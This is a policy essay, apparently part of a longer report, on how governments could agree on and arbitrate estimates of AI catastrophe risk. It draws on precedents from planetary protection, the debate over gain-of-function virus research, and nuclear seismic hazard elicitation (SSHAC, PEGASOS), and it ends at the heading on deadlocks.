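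In 1969 COSPAR, an international body, adopted an overall limit of one in 1,000 on the chance of contaminating a planet during the "period of biological exploration", the time scientists would need to search it for life. Each spacefaring nation received a share of that risk, even though some were Cold War rivals.

To check a mission against its share, engineers multiplied six quantities:

*Pc* = *N* × *R* × *Ps* × *Pi* × *Pr* × *Pg*

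*N* is the number of organisms on the spacecraft before sterilisation, and *R* is the fraction that survives sterilisation. *Ps* is the chance that an organism survives the journey, *Pi* the chance that the spacecraft hits the planet, *Pr* the chance that the organism escapes from the spacecraft, and *Pg* the chance that it then grows. When the product of these terms is small, it is close to the probability of contamination, *Pc*.

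Engineers could estimate the chance of a crash from past crashes and model how organisms would escape, but they had little scientific basis for estimating *Pg*, the probability of growth. According to the National Research Council's *Preventing the Forward Contamination of Mars* (2006), estimates of *Pg* made between 1964 and 1978 varied by a factor of ten billion.

Whoever chose the probability of growth in effect chose how much sterilisation the engineers had to do, as an invented example shows. Suppose a lander carries 300,000 organisms, one in 100 survives the journey, and one in 100 of the survivors escapes, so that 30 reach the soil. If each has a one in ten million chance of growing, the probability of contamination is 3 in a million, and the lander meets a limit of one in 10,000 without any sterilisation. If each has a one in 1,000 chance, the probability is 3%, and sterilisation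 must kill all but one organism in 300.

After NASA's Viking landers returned data from Mars, the US National Research Council in 1978 set separate probabilities for different parts of the planet, from one in ten million down to less than one in ten billion. The National Academies describe these values as subjective, and scientists continued to dispute them.

### From probabilities to categories

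In 1982 NASA proposed a different system, which COSPAR adopted in 1984. It sorted missions into categories by destination and by whether they would fly past, orbit or land, and set requirements for each category. A mission to a body of no interest for studying the origin of life had no requirements, while a Mars lander had to meet strict cleanliness rules.

COSPAR later took those rules from the Viking programme. A lander that was not looking for life could carry up to 300,000 bacterial spores on its surfaces, averaging no more than 300 per square metre. Technicians can heat a sample to 80°C, incubate it for three days and count the colonies that grow. The count measures contamination imperfectly, because laboratory cultures may miss 99% of the microbes in a population. But laboratories that disagree about the number of spores can repeat the test, which they could never do for growth on Mars.

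The disputed probability was still implicit, though. As the National Academies point out, anyone who requires a low chance of contamination and then chooses a level of cleanliness has implicitly assumed a probability of growth. COSPAR (2026) still says its spore limits came from an older probability-based approach. Categories let nations agree on how to clean a spacecraft without first agreeing on that probability. Testable limits might let them agree on rules for AI in the same way.

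### Yes-or-no questions for icy moons

COSPAR kept a numerical limit for moons such as Jupiter's Europa, which probably has an ocean under its ice. A mission there had to have less than a one in 10,000 chance of delivering a microbe that could grow. In 2000 an American committee worked through an example with a longer version of the formula and got 3.8 in 100,000, which is below the limit.

A second committee rejected that method in the National Research Council's *Binary Decision Trees* (2012), objecting that it treated related causes of death as independent. The committee of 2000 had multiplied the fraction of microbes that would survive the cruise through space by the fraction that would survive radiation near Europa, reducing the number of survivors by a factor of between a million and 100 billion. But the cruise and the radiation would have killed many of the same microbes, so the calculation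 counted some deaths twice.

The microbes' chances of reaching the ocean were also linked, because most of the survivors might get there if the craft landed where surface ice sinks towards the ocean, and none would if it landed elsewhere. The 2012 committee considered the chance of landing at such a site the only factor that scientists could estimate with much confidence, and it saw no defensible way to improve the estimates of the others.

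It recommended seven yes-or-no questions instead, each about whether current data support a particular reason to think contamination won't happen. The questions cover whether the moon could support life from Earth, whether anything on the craft could reach a habitable place, and whether the organisms would survive. A yes to any of the first six exempts the mission from the strictest precautions. If only the seventh answer is yes, the engineers must heat sealed components moderately. If every answer is no, they must sterilise the craft thoroughly or perhaps cancel the mission.

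Answering the questions one at a time keeps a poor estimate of one factor from distorting the others. It also lets people see which question they disagree on. But they still have to decide how much evidence is enough for a yes, and a yes that barely qualifies counts the same as a certain one.

COSPAR did not take the advice. Its newest policy, approved in November 2025, keeps the limit of one in 10,000 for icy worlds and applies it over 1,000 years. The panel that endorsed the policy included members from the American, Chinese and Russian space programmes. A mission must take precautions unless its team shows that the mission meets the limit.

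Some teams can do this without estimating the probability of growth. For Ganymede, another of Jupiter's moons, researchers calculated that material from a crash would take at least 7,000 years to reach ice warm enough for life, far longer than the 1,000 years the limit covers. Europa and Saturn's moon Enceladus may have water close to the surface, and COSPAR expects that missions there would find it very hard to qualify. The limit is easiest to apply where a physical fact shows, by a wide margin, whether a mission meets it.

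COSPAR uses six yes-or-no questions to decide which rules apply to samples that a spacecraft brings back from small bodies and icy worlds. The strictest rules apply if the answer to all six is "no" or "uncertain", so uncertainty counts against the mission when Earth is the planet at risk.

This is the best precedent for a common numerical limit, but governments gave up very little to get it. COSPAR cannot refuse a launch. COSPAR (2024) describes its policy as voluntary and not legally binding, and its editors wanted to "limit the perception of COSPAR as a regulator". They also changed the reporting rules, so that a mission makes its case to the national body that authorises it and need not send COSPAR sensitive details. Governments would give up much more to an AI authority that could block a release, which might be worth billions of dollars to the country.

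### One set of accident records, two answers

The dispute over dangerous virus research had higher stakes. In 2011 two teams reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu spreads among people. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. A US advisory board first wanted the journals to withhold some details, then voted for full publication, by 12 to 6 for one paper. The researchers paused this work for a year, and the argument resumed in 2014 after accidents at leading US government laboratories (Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*).

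One group of scientists asked for a halt to the research until someone produced a "quantitative, objective and credible" assessment. Another group, which included the leaders of both ferret studies, replied that the research was safe and essential, and that its risks and benefits were hard to assess accurately. That October the White House suspended funding for some research of this kind.

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on research intended to create novel potential pandemic pathogens*, wanted numbers because qualitative arguments had failed to settle the matter. They used American records from 2004 to 2010, which included four infections among high-security laboratory staff in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about one per 500 laboratory-years. They assumed that each infection had a 5–60% chance of starting a wider outbreak.

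One estimate put the chance of a pandemic that would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people at 0.01–0.1% per laboratory per year. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), reports this as an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. Multiplying the two lowest figures gives 200 deaths, so the published range is narrower than its inputs imply.

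Ron Fouchier, who led one of the ferret studies, started from the same records and reached a very different answer. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, he noted that none of the recorded infections involved a virus, then adjusted for the precautions in his own laboratory in Rotterdam. The table shows his calculation.

| Step | Adjustment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Infections per worker per year | Fewer than one in 70,000 | 14 in a million |
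| Sealed cabinets, training, working in pairs | Divide by 10 | 1.4 in a million |
| Vaccination | Divide by about 3 | 0.5 in a million |
| Antiviral drugs | Divide by 5 | 0.1 in a million |
| Chance that an infection spreads | Start from 5–60% | 5–60% |
| Infected worker sheds less virus | Divide by 100 | 0.05–0.6% |
| Quarantine | Divide by 100 | 5–60 in a million |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | Divide by 2 | 2.5–30 in a million |

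Multiplying the chance of infection by the chance of spread, and allowing for ten workers, gives at most a 3 in 100 billion chance of an outbreak per year. Fouchier expressed this as less than one outbreak every 33 billion years and called the risk negligible. His estimates are 30 to 40 million times lower than those of Lipsitch and Inglesby.

Some of his adjustments are based on evidence, such as the trials of antiviral drugs. But he wrote that nobody knew how much safer the special equipment and training made his laboratory, and that he had assumed a factor of at least ten. He also treated the precautions as independent, although antiviral drugs and quarantine both depend on someone noticing the exposure. Together they reduce the risk 500-fold in his calculation, but if one exposure in ten goes unnoticed, they reduce it only about tenfold.

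In *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015), Lipsitch and Inglesby applied the rule of three to the absence of viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years. They found that the true rate could still be as high as 1.5 per 1,000, not much below the 2 per 1,000 they had started with. They added that viruses had infected people in or from high-security laboratories in several other countries, and that laboratories often fail to report infections.

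Fouchier knew his laboratory better than his critics did, and he had the most to lose from a ban. An AI authority would often face the same problem, because the developer and its government would know the most about a system and would usually want it approved.

### What the American policy rested on

The NIH hired a company, Gryphon Scientific, to make an independent assessment. *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (Ritterson and Casagrande, 2017) explains that the government wanted the absolute risk of an accident, but the company had too little data to provide it. Human error was the largest source of risk. A worker was about 30 times as likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm as the fan was to fail. Yet the company found only one set of measurements of human error from biological laboratories, a study of animal bites among veterinary technicians in Minnesota. It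 took its other error rates from aerospace and nuclear power.

Gryphon therefore measured marginal risk. Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, describes the aim as finding the change in risk compared with research on unmodified viruses. This comparison could show which experiments were riskier than others, but not whether experiments on unmodified viruses were safe enough. Ritterson and Casagrande found that the lack of absolute numbers left people arguing about the acceptable level of risk and distracted them from the policy.

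The work did give others enough to attempt an absolute figure. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* draws on Gryphon's report to put the yearly chance that an American laboratory accident with such viruses causes a pandemic at 0.002–0.1%. Even if a hundred laboratories shared the lowest of those risks equally, each would have a risk thousands of times higher than Fouchier's upper estimate. An independent assessment made his figure look much too low, but officials could still disagree over a fiftyfold range.

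The White House guidance of January 2017 did not depend on any of these numbers. Higher officials had to review research likely to produce a virus that was both highly transmissible and highly virulent. They could approve funding only if the project satisfied eight principles. For example, the virus had to be a credible source of a future pandemic, there had to be no safer method available, and the potential benefits had to justify the potential risks. The US health department adopted a similar policy that December and resumed funding.

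The department reviewed four proposals over the next seven years, according to Epstein. Officials approved two with changes, funded only the less dangerous part of a third and rejected the fourth. But in a survey of biosafety staff, 63 of 361 respondents said their institutions did research that might create such viruses. Either many respondents misunderstood the definition, or most of the research was not being reviewed.

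The wording also caused a public dispute. In 2021 Senator Rand Paul insisted that the NIH had funded "gain-of-function" research in Wuhan, and Anthony Fauci, a senior NIH official, denied it. Paul used the term for any work that made a virus more dangerous, while Fauci used it for work that required the special review. The NIH had attached a more exact condition to the Wuhan grant. If a modified virus grew to more than ten times the concentration of the original, the laboratory had to stop and report it.

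The US government thus got its scientists back to work without settling a disagreement far wider than the one about AI. It could do this because it controlled the funding and could impose a procedure on both sides. An international authority would need its members' consent, and the American policy did not even cover private research in the United States.

### Cooperation when the danger point is uncertain

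Governments might fail to cooperate even if they all accepted one honest estimate. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this kind of problem with a game about climate change in *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012). They divided 400 students into groups of ten. Each student had 20 chips to keep or give to a common pool. Ten of the chips were worth €0.10 each if kept, and the other ten were worth €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the pool fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15.

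Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips. Others knew only that it lay between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely. In other versions, the size of the loss was uncertain, between €10 and €20. Before contributing, the students could propose a target for the group and say how much they intended to give, but neither was binding.

With a known threshold, cooperation can sustain itself. If everyone gives 15 chips, each student gives up €6 and the group just reaches 150. A student who then keeps all 15 chips saves €6 but loses €15 because the group falls short. An uncertain threshold removes this incentive to give. At 150 chips, giving another €1 chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the student who gives it, who also gets €0.05 back from the pool. The chip is worth €2 to the whole group, so everyone would be better off if everyone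 gave more, but each student does better by giving less.

The students behaved largely as predicted. Groups that knew the threshold usually avoided the loss, even when its size was uncertain. When the threshold was uncertain, students still proposed ambitious targets, but cooperation then collapsed. In a 2014 follow-up, Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the threshold's range and found that groups often succeeded when it was narrow but almost always failed when it was wide. With the first game's payoffs, the dividing line should be a range of about 16 chips, because beyond that, contributing an expensive chip costs a player more than they can expect to save by it.

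This suggests that, for AI, agreeing on how bad a catastrophe would be matters less than knowing how far developers can go before it happens. A common estimate with a very wide range could tempt each government to let its own companies go a little further. But the students could not inspect or punish one another, and a treaty could let governments do both. The students also accepted the same odds because the experimenters had set them, whereas governments would argue over the odds too.

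### Why a government might shade its estimate

A government has a reason to adjust its estimate if it knows the estimate will decide a case. Suppose three governments put the risk from a system at 1%, 3% and 8%, and the authority refuses any system whose average estimate is above 5%. The average is 4%, so the system passes. The third government could block it by reporting 12% instead of 8%, which would raise the average to 5.3%. Engine failures would soon expose a manufacturer that gave a false failure rate, but there would be no record to show that 12% was wrong.

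A government whose companies lead in AI would often prefer a low estimate, so that those companies could release their next model. A rival government could give a high estimate to slow them down. A country with no major AI company would lose less if a release were refused and would also be harmed by any catastrophe, so it could more easily be cautious.

Each of these motives can also lead a government to the opposite position. A leading country might welcome a high estimate if a halt would preserve its lead, and a country close behind might give a low one to keep its chance of catching up. Poorer countries may care most about the benefits they would miss. In the interview that 张 republished, Miailhe describes the anxiety of African countries that are still building power and internet networks but already feel forced to join the AI race. He argues that slowing the race would give them time,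 but a government that expects AI to help it catch up might see a delay as a way to keep it poor.

Since the direction of the bias is hard to predict, an authority couldn't correct for it. A government can also give a biased estimate without lying. Published estimates of AI catastrophe range from a fraction of 1% to 50% or more, so officials can find a respected expert who supports almost any position, and they may sincerely believe the one they choose. A government may also have secret evidence that justifies an unusual estimate, but if it can't show that evidence, others can't tell whether it is being honest or bargaining. These problems are a strong argument for leaving the estimates to people whom governments do not control.

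### What governments said in 2026

The United States and China, whose agreement matters most, have begun to talk about AI risk in general terms. In September the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

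US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, 2026) notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. None of these reported remarks included a probability of catastrophe or a limit on one.

China also published version 3.0 of its AI safety governance framework in September. In the interview, Miailhe welcomed it for naming loss of control and malicious use among the dangers of AI, but he did not mention any probability in it. The EU's rules set no maximum probability.

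Publicly, then, these governments have come closer to agreeing on which dangers to prevent than on how likely those dangers are. Miailhe thinks even that agreement is incomplete, because countries still lack a common way to classify AI risks, identify incidents and assign responsibility.

He proposes that the United States and China start with a narrow task, such as detecting and responding to AI incidents, and include other countries later. His model is the cooperation between France and Germany on coal and steel after the Second World War, which came before wider European integration. Governments could start reporting incidents to one another without agreeing on a probability, and the reports would give later estimates a better basis. He also warns that a limit is of little use unless countries can verify and enforce it before anyone reaches it.

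### One rule for different reasons

People can agree on a particular outcome without agreeing on the principles behind it, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an "incompletely theorized agreement". The Mars rules show how such an agreement can last. Early planners wanted clean landers because microbes from Earth might multiply on Mars. By 1992 the US National Research Council considered this too unlikely to justify severe cleaning, but it still wanted clean landers because microbes from one mission could confuse a later search for life. Two people who each accepted a different one of these reasons could have approved the same limit on spores.

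The American virus policy contained another example. Epstein considers its most important principle the one that barred scientists from creating a virus unless something like it might plausibly cause a pandemic anyway. Someone who feared laboratory accidents could support this because it ruled out needless danger, and so could someone who trusted the laboratories, because research on a virus that would never otherwise exist does little to protect anyone. Epstein reports that the policy's 2024 successor left the principle out.

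Whether governments with different estimates of AI risk could do the same depends largely on how much they would have to give up to follow the rule. Suppose a rule would halve the probability of catastrophe, and two governments each value avoiding a catastrophe at 10,000 units. One puts the probability at 0.1%, so the rule is worth 5 units to it. The other puts it at 25%, so the rule is worth 1,250. If following the rule means giving up 3 units each, both should sign it without having to change their estimates.

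The sceptical government can accept a more expensive rule if the rule has a second benefit. If the rule also prevented cybercrime that would cost that government 20 units, the government should accept a cost of up to 25. Controls on who can use a dangerous model might have such a benefit. A long halt to development would be much harder to justify to the sceptical government, because it would cost more and most of its value would depend on the disputed probability. The worried government would then have to decide whether to sign a rule worth 25 units to its partner when it would have accepted a cost of up to 1,250 for a stronger one.

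## Who would arbitrate the estimates

If a treaty relies on a probability, even one used only to choose the limit in a test, somebody has to set the figure. That means choosing the experts, writing the questions, weighing the answers, ruling on objections and revising the figure as evidence changes. Whoever does any of these jobs has some control over the result. An arbiter who chose only the sceptics from the 2023 project would have reported a risk of 0.12%, while one who chose only the worried experts would have reported 20%.

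Experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and that conflicts of interest could distort the process. They preferred to involve several groups, but those groups would still need a way to arrive at one figure. American nuclear regulators developed a method for doing this after two teams of experts gave them very different answers.

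### Two studies of the same earthquakes

In the 1980s the US Geological Survey reconsidered whether an earthquake like the 1886 one in Charleston, South Carolina, could happen elsewhere on the east coast. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission needed to know what this meant for the nuclear plants it regulated. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute, the power industry's research body, each used expert judgments to calculate how often shaking at plants east of the Rocky Mountains would exceed various levels.

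The two studies ranked the sites in about the same order, according to the National Research Council. But Livermore's figures were consistently higher, and the average estimates differed by orders of magnitude. Livermore's first investigation found technical causes, such as the teams' different models of ground motion and the correction for local soil that only Livermore had made. These differences did not explain why competent people had chosen such different inputs.

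Researchers at Livermore later traced the gap to how each study had questioned its experts. Once they allowed for this, the averages differed only by small factors. An AI authority probably couldn't count on narrowing a gap that much, because the two sides of the 2023 project had already answered the same question after long discussion, and their estimates remained far apart.

### An integrator instead of a vote

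The NRC, the US Department of Energy and the industry institute then sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, whose 1997 procedure engineers call SSHAC. *Use of Technical Expert Panels* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1998) summarises the procedure. The committee found that hazard studies commonly disagreed because of their procedures rather than their science. Nobody was clearly responsible for the combined result, experts acted as both advocates and judges, and sponsors chose in advance the formula for combining answers.

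The most elaborate form of SSHAC gives responsibility to a "technical facilitator/integrator". This is usually two or three people who together understand earthquakes, hazard calculations and how to question experts. They must defend the final result but may not simply substitute their own opinions.

Budnitz and colleagues distinguish four kinds of consensus. Experts might all believe the same value, all believe the same probability distribution, agree that a distribution represents the views of their panel, or agree that it represents the views of the whole informed scientific community. The integrator seeks the fourth kind, which is usually the easiest to reach. A person who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 0.1% and another who puts it at 25% could both accept that a third of informed experts put it above 5%.

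The integrator first selects experts and trains them to express their beliefs as probabilities. At the first workshop, the experts identify the questions that affect the hazard most and the data that bear on them. At the second, advocates of rival models argue their cases and the experts question them. Listeners must be able to explain an argument back to the person who made it. The experts then give preliminary estimates. At the third workshop, they see how each choice changes the calculated hazard and may revise their estimates. Each expert finally gives a personal estimate and an estimate of the range of opinion in the whole community. The integrator combines these estimates and documents the reasons.

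The usual aim is to weight experts equally, but Budnitz and colleagues allow exceptions for outliers. One earlier study included an expert who was certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity would occur throughout the northeastern United States. Equal weighting on a panel of five would give that view a fifth of the total. If the panel agreed that only one specialist in a hundred would support it, the integrator could reduce its weight to 1%.

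Applied to AI, this adjustment could decide a case. If four panellists put the risk at 0.1% and the fifth puts it at 50%, the equally weighted average is about 10%. If the fifth gets a weight of 1%, the average is about 0.6%, so the weighting would determine whether the estimate exceeds a limit of 5%. Earthquake specialists know roughly who belongs to their field, but the share of informed people who consider AI very dangerous depends on whether the field includes developers, professional forecasters, security officials or the effective altruists who took part in the 2022 tournament. Governments could disagree about that definition as much as about the probability.

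The NRC has since changed the aim. In its 2018 *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies*, the goal is to represent the "technically defensible interpretations" of the evidence, including a best estimate, the spread around it and the outer limits. Experts should leave out a view they consider indefensible rather than give it a tiny weight. They can at least compare earthquake models with recorded shaking. When the subject is loss of control of AI, a sceptic might call long theoretical arguments indefensible, and a worried expert might say the same about assuming that the world will keep changing slowly.

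The NRC guidance acknowledges that no numerical test can prove that a study has captured the right range. Confidence comes from following the procedure and from a panel of independent reviewers who watch the work from start to finish. The regulator may still reject the result.

### A rejected estimate in Switzerland

In 1999 the Swiss nuclear regulator, now called ENSI, told the country's plant operators to update their earthquake estimates. The operators paid for PEGASOS, a study of four sites that used the most elaborate level of SSHAC and finished in 2004. ENSI's *PEGASOS* describes the regulator's assessment of the study as mainly positive, but the results had a substantial spread.

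Jens-Uwe Klügel, a risk analyst at one of the plants, argued in *Problems in the application of the SSHAC probability method* (2005) that the method itself could greatly overestimate the hazard in seismically quiet regions, because nothing stopped uncertainties from accumulating. He reported that the preliminary results had failed all his benchmark tests. Musson, Toro and colleagues replied in *Evaluating hazard results for Switzerland and how not to do it* (2005) that the tests were just other hazard calculations, often based on questionable assumptions.

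Greater uncertainty can raise an average estimate. If three experts put a yearly risk at one in 1,000, one in 10,000 and one in 100,000, the average is about one in 2,700. If two more experts put it at one in 100 and one in a million, the middle estimate stays at one in 10,000, but the average rises to one in 450. An AI authority that used averages might likewise report a higher risk if it recorded its uncertainty more fully.

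The operators began a refinement project in 2008. According to swissnuclear (2024), the operators' association, it involved 25 key experts from eight European countries and the United States, and finished in 2013 with average hazards generally below those of PEGASOS. ENSI (2015) accepted the project's work on how shaking travels and how local ground alters it, but rejected the model of where and how often earthquakes start, and therefore the final results.

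Much of the fall in the estimated hazard seemed to come from the earthquake-source model, on which the project had spent the least effort. The experts finished their work on it in 2011, but ENSI said nobody fully saw its effect on the estimate until a meeting in 2013, when the plan left the experts no time to reconsider.

The project's technical leaders called the criticisms unfounded. In *Position on the ENSI late stage review observations of the PRP*, Abrahamson and Coppersmith (2015) listed more than two years of meetings at which the experts had discussed the disputed earthquake records. They also accused the reviewers of offering their own interpretations, when the reviewers' job was to judge whether the experts had justified theirs.

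The two sides used different rules. ENSI gave priority to the 1997 procedure, under which experts should represent the informed community, so its reviewers expected the four teams' estimates of the largest possible earthquake to overlap considerably. Abrahamson and Coppersmith followed NRC guidance from 2012, which had replaced that wording, and said experts were not required to represent a "community view". An AI treaty could face the same dispute if it named a procedure without specifying the edition.

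ENSI ended the argument by replacing the rejected model with one from the Swiss Seismological Service. The combined results were mostly higher than those of either the refinement project or the Service's own study, according to ENSI's *Updated seismic hazard assumptions require new safety cases to be drawn up*. Operators had until the end of 2020 to show that their plants could withstand the stronger shaking.

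ENSI could do this because it had the legal power to decide and a rival model to use. An international AI authority would have that power only if states ceded it. It would also need to work much faster. ENSI's *Verfügung* (2016), the formal order that imposed the new assumptions, came 17 years after the regulator first asked for an update. A study on this scale might produce a background estimate for a class of AI systems but could not assess each new system before release.

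### Weighting experts by their test results

An arbiter could test the experts rather than judge them personally. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that weights experts by their answers to test questions. TU Delft's *Questions of interest and calibration questions* explains that the organisers know the answers but the experts do not.

For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The expert should think there is a 5% chance that the truth is below the low value, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one and a 95% chance that it is below the high one. Over many questions, the true answers should therefore fall into the four resulting ranges 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. If *p*ᵢ is the expected share for each range, *s*ᵢ is the actual share and *N* is the number of questions, the mismatch is

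*D* = 2*N* × Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ)

The calibration score is roughly the chance that an expert whose probabilities were right would get a mismatch at least this large through bad luck. A second score is higher when the expert's ranges are narrower. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores.

The weights can differ greatly. An expert who answers 20 questions, with 2, 8, 8 and 2 of the true values falling in the four ranges, gets a calibration score of about 0.62. An overconfident colleague with 5 in each range gets about 0.00014. If their ranges are equally informative, the first expert gets about 4,500 times the weight of the second.

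*Expert elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reviewed 33 applications of the method and found that fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate. Weighted combinations of their estimates were more accurate and informative than equally weighted ones. These results are a good reason to test experts before relying on their estimates.

Suitable test questions are hard to find for AI. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites advice that the Classical Method probably needs more than ten. An arbiter could easily write enough questions about AI benchmarks, company revenues or cyberattacks, but nobody knows whether skill at answering them carries over to estimating the risk of catastrophe.

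The choice of questions could also decide which side gets more weight. Questions about AI benchmarks would have favoured the experts in the 2022 tournament, who underestimated AI progress less than the superforecasters did, while questions about slow-changing quantities would have favoured people who expect little change. Critics of Cooke's method have long objected that its weights are sensitive to the choice of questions.

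Forecasters are harder to score fairly when the questions are related. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) shows that a perfectly calibrated expert can score very badly because of one anomaly that affects many answers. If a single advance in training raised scores on ten AI benchmarks, a forecaster who failed to foresee it would get all ten wrong, and Cooke's standard formula would count ten separate mistakes.

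*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* had no true answers against which to check its experts' ransomware estimates. It instead checked whether experts who were far from the consensus reported more uncertainty. This can expose careless answers, but it would also penalise an expert who confidently disagreed with the others and was right.

### The candidates

Several existing bodies could do part of the work. The table compares them with a technical body that states might create.

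| Body | Who appoints it | Evidence it can see | Do governments approve its text? | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | General Assembly | Mainly published research | No | Not required by its mandate |
| International AI Safety Report | Britain chose the chair; governments nominate advisers | Mainly published research | They comment, but the writers decide | None of its own |
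| Network of government AI institutes | Each member government | Models that developers agree to share | Each institute answers to its government | No joint estimate |
| Private evaluators such as METR | Usually the developer invites them | What the developer allows | No | Mostly verdicts in words |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Independent of governments | Expert judgments and public evidence | No | Many published estimates |
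| Technical body of a future agency | The treaty would decide | Could include a right of inspection | The treaty would decide | Could be part of its job |

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The Secretary-General proposes them and the General Assembly appoints them, which gives countries without large AI companies more of a say than any other candidate arbitrator would. But the panel's yearly reports summarise research without prescribing policy, its mandate excludes military uses, and it cannot compel companies to disclose information. The United States also voted in February 2026 against appointing the panel's members, so the country with the most advanced AI companies might not accept its estimate.

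The International AI Safety Report already resembles a SSHAC study in some ways. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, more than 100 experts contribute, and it describes disagreements instead of forcing a consensus. It could add a numerical range of informed opinion without changing much else. A sceptical government might object to Bengio as the integrator, though, because he has warned publicly about extinction. Two chairs with opposing views could help, provided there were rules for what happens when they disagree.

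Government AI institutes have more technical staff and sometimes test models before release. An international network of these institutes began in 2024 with ten founding members, which did not include China. The institutes could agree on how to run a test, as they have begun to do in joint exercises. They would find it harder to judge a probability neutrally, since their governments may want a particular answer.

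Private evaluators can see more when a company cooperates, but METR's review of Anthropic, for example, depended on Anthropic to grant access and permit publication. Participants in a workshop reported by Jackson and colleagues wanted to bar any organisation from auditing a developer it also serves. One proposal is to assign evaluators at random from an approved pool, so that a developer cannot choose a friendly one.

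The bodies that governments recognise do not publish probabilities of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute does, but it has no official authority. States could ask a forecasting organisation to collect the estimates and a scientific panel to oversee the work. Some workshop participants suggested a similar division for risk models, in which developers would have to produce the first version and outsiders with independent information would check, challenge or extend it.

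Only a new agency could be given the right to inspect companies in every member state. Its designers would have to weigh broad participation against speed. Jackson and colleagues note that a large, inclusive process may be more legitimate but offers more chances for strategic pressure, while a small specialist body can work faster but may struggle to win trust or get access to information.

### Approval line by line

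Workshop participants saw some appeal in copying the climate panel, the IPCC. Research groups develop climate models independently, and the panel's authors assess the results together. Governments nominate authors and elect a bureau of scientists that oversees the selection. The authors write long chapters, and experts and governments comment on drafts. Government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus. Authors attend to check that each change agrees with the chapters.

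A government will find it hard to dismiss a sentence it has approved, which is the main attraction of government approval for an AI authority. But any delegation can delay a sentence it dislikes. In 2014, governments removed charts grouping countries' emissions by income from a summary, although the material remained in the full report. Workshop participants thought the need for consensus had exposed the panel to pressure from governments that preferred cautious estimates. They also said its reports had understated the pace of climate change relative to the upper range of its projections.

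A single probability of AI catastrophe would be easy to attack. Delegates who had to agree on every line might accept only a range as wide as 0.1% to 25%, which would leave most of the difficult decisions open. Governments could instead approve the definitions, the procedure and the method of choosing experts before anyone gives an estimate. The integrator would then publish the figure without needing their approval. Governments would still have influence, but they would have to use it before they knew how it would affect the result.

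States would also need rules for updating the figure. Workshop participants generally thought that new evidence, not just a fixed schedule, should trigger a revision. Examples could include a much more capable model, a new kind of attack or the failure of an important assumption. If the same people decide when to revise and what the new figure should be, they can delay an unwelcome change. A separate reviewer could keep a public list of the assumptions behind the figure and order a revision when one of them fails.

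### Evidence that only some people can see

Developers hold much of the best evidence about their new models, and intelligence services hold some of the evidence about attackers. The workshop participants favoured tiered disclosure, in which everyone would see the broad findings but only trusted technical bodies would see detailed scenarios and numbers. Participants thought outsiders might often learn more from a risk model's structure than from its exact values, which can be more sensitive.

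This would protect secrets but leave most governments unable to check the number. An integrator could reduce the problem by publishing two figures, one based on public evidence and one that also includes the secret evidence. If the first were one in 10,000 per year and the second were one in 1,000, governments would know that the secret evidence had raised the estimate tenfold. Cleared experts from rival governments could check whether that evidence justified the increase. In some cases, though, even the size of the change might reveal too much.

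Companies also need a reason to report bad news. Participants proposed legal protection for developers and evaluators who disclose a danger in good faith before a remedy exists. They also pointed to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs because airlines hesitated to share data directly with their regulator. An AI version would need a host that neither companies nor governments control.

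### Too few independent experts

The same people can hold several roles in a specialised dispute. Kevin Coppersmith helped write the original SSHAC procedure, co-wrote the reply to Klügel, defended the refinement project against ENSI and then co-wrote the NRC's 2018 guidance. Nothing suggests that he acted improperly, but a field with few specialists cannot easily find new judges for every appeal.

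The people who know the newest AI systems best often work for the developers, own shares in those companies or depend on them for access. Workshop participants said that people who understand both AI and a particular danger, such as biological weapons, are especially rare. Excluding everyone with a connection to a developer could leave a panel that doesn't understand the evidence.

SSHAC offers a way to use these people without letting them decide. A "resource expert" presents data and explains its limits, and a "proponent expert" argues for a particular model and answers challenges, but neither helps weigh the rival models. A developer's employees could fill both roles, and people without financial ties could make the judgment. The NRC guidance lets a member of the judging team argue for a model and then return to judging impartially, as long as everyone knows about the switch. An AI authority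 should probably forbid that, because billions of dollars would be at stake.

### Who wins a deadlock

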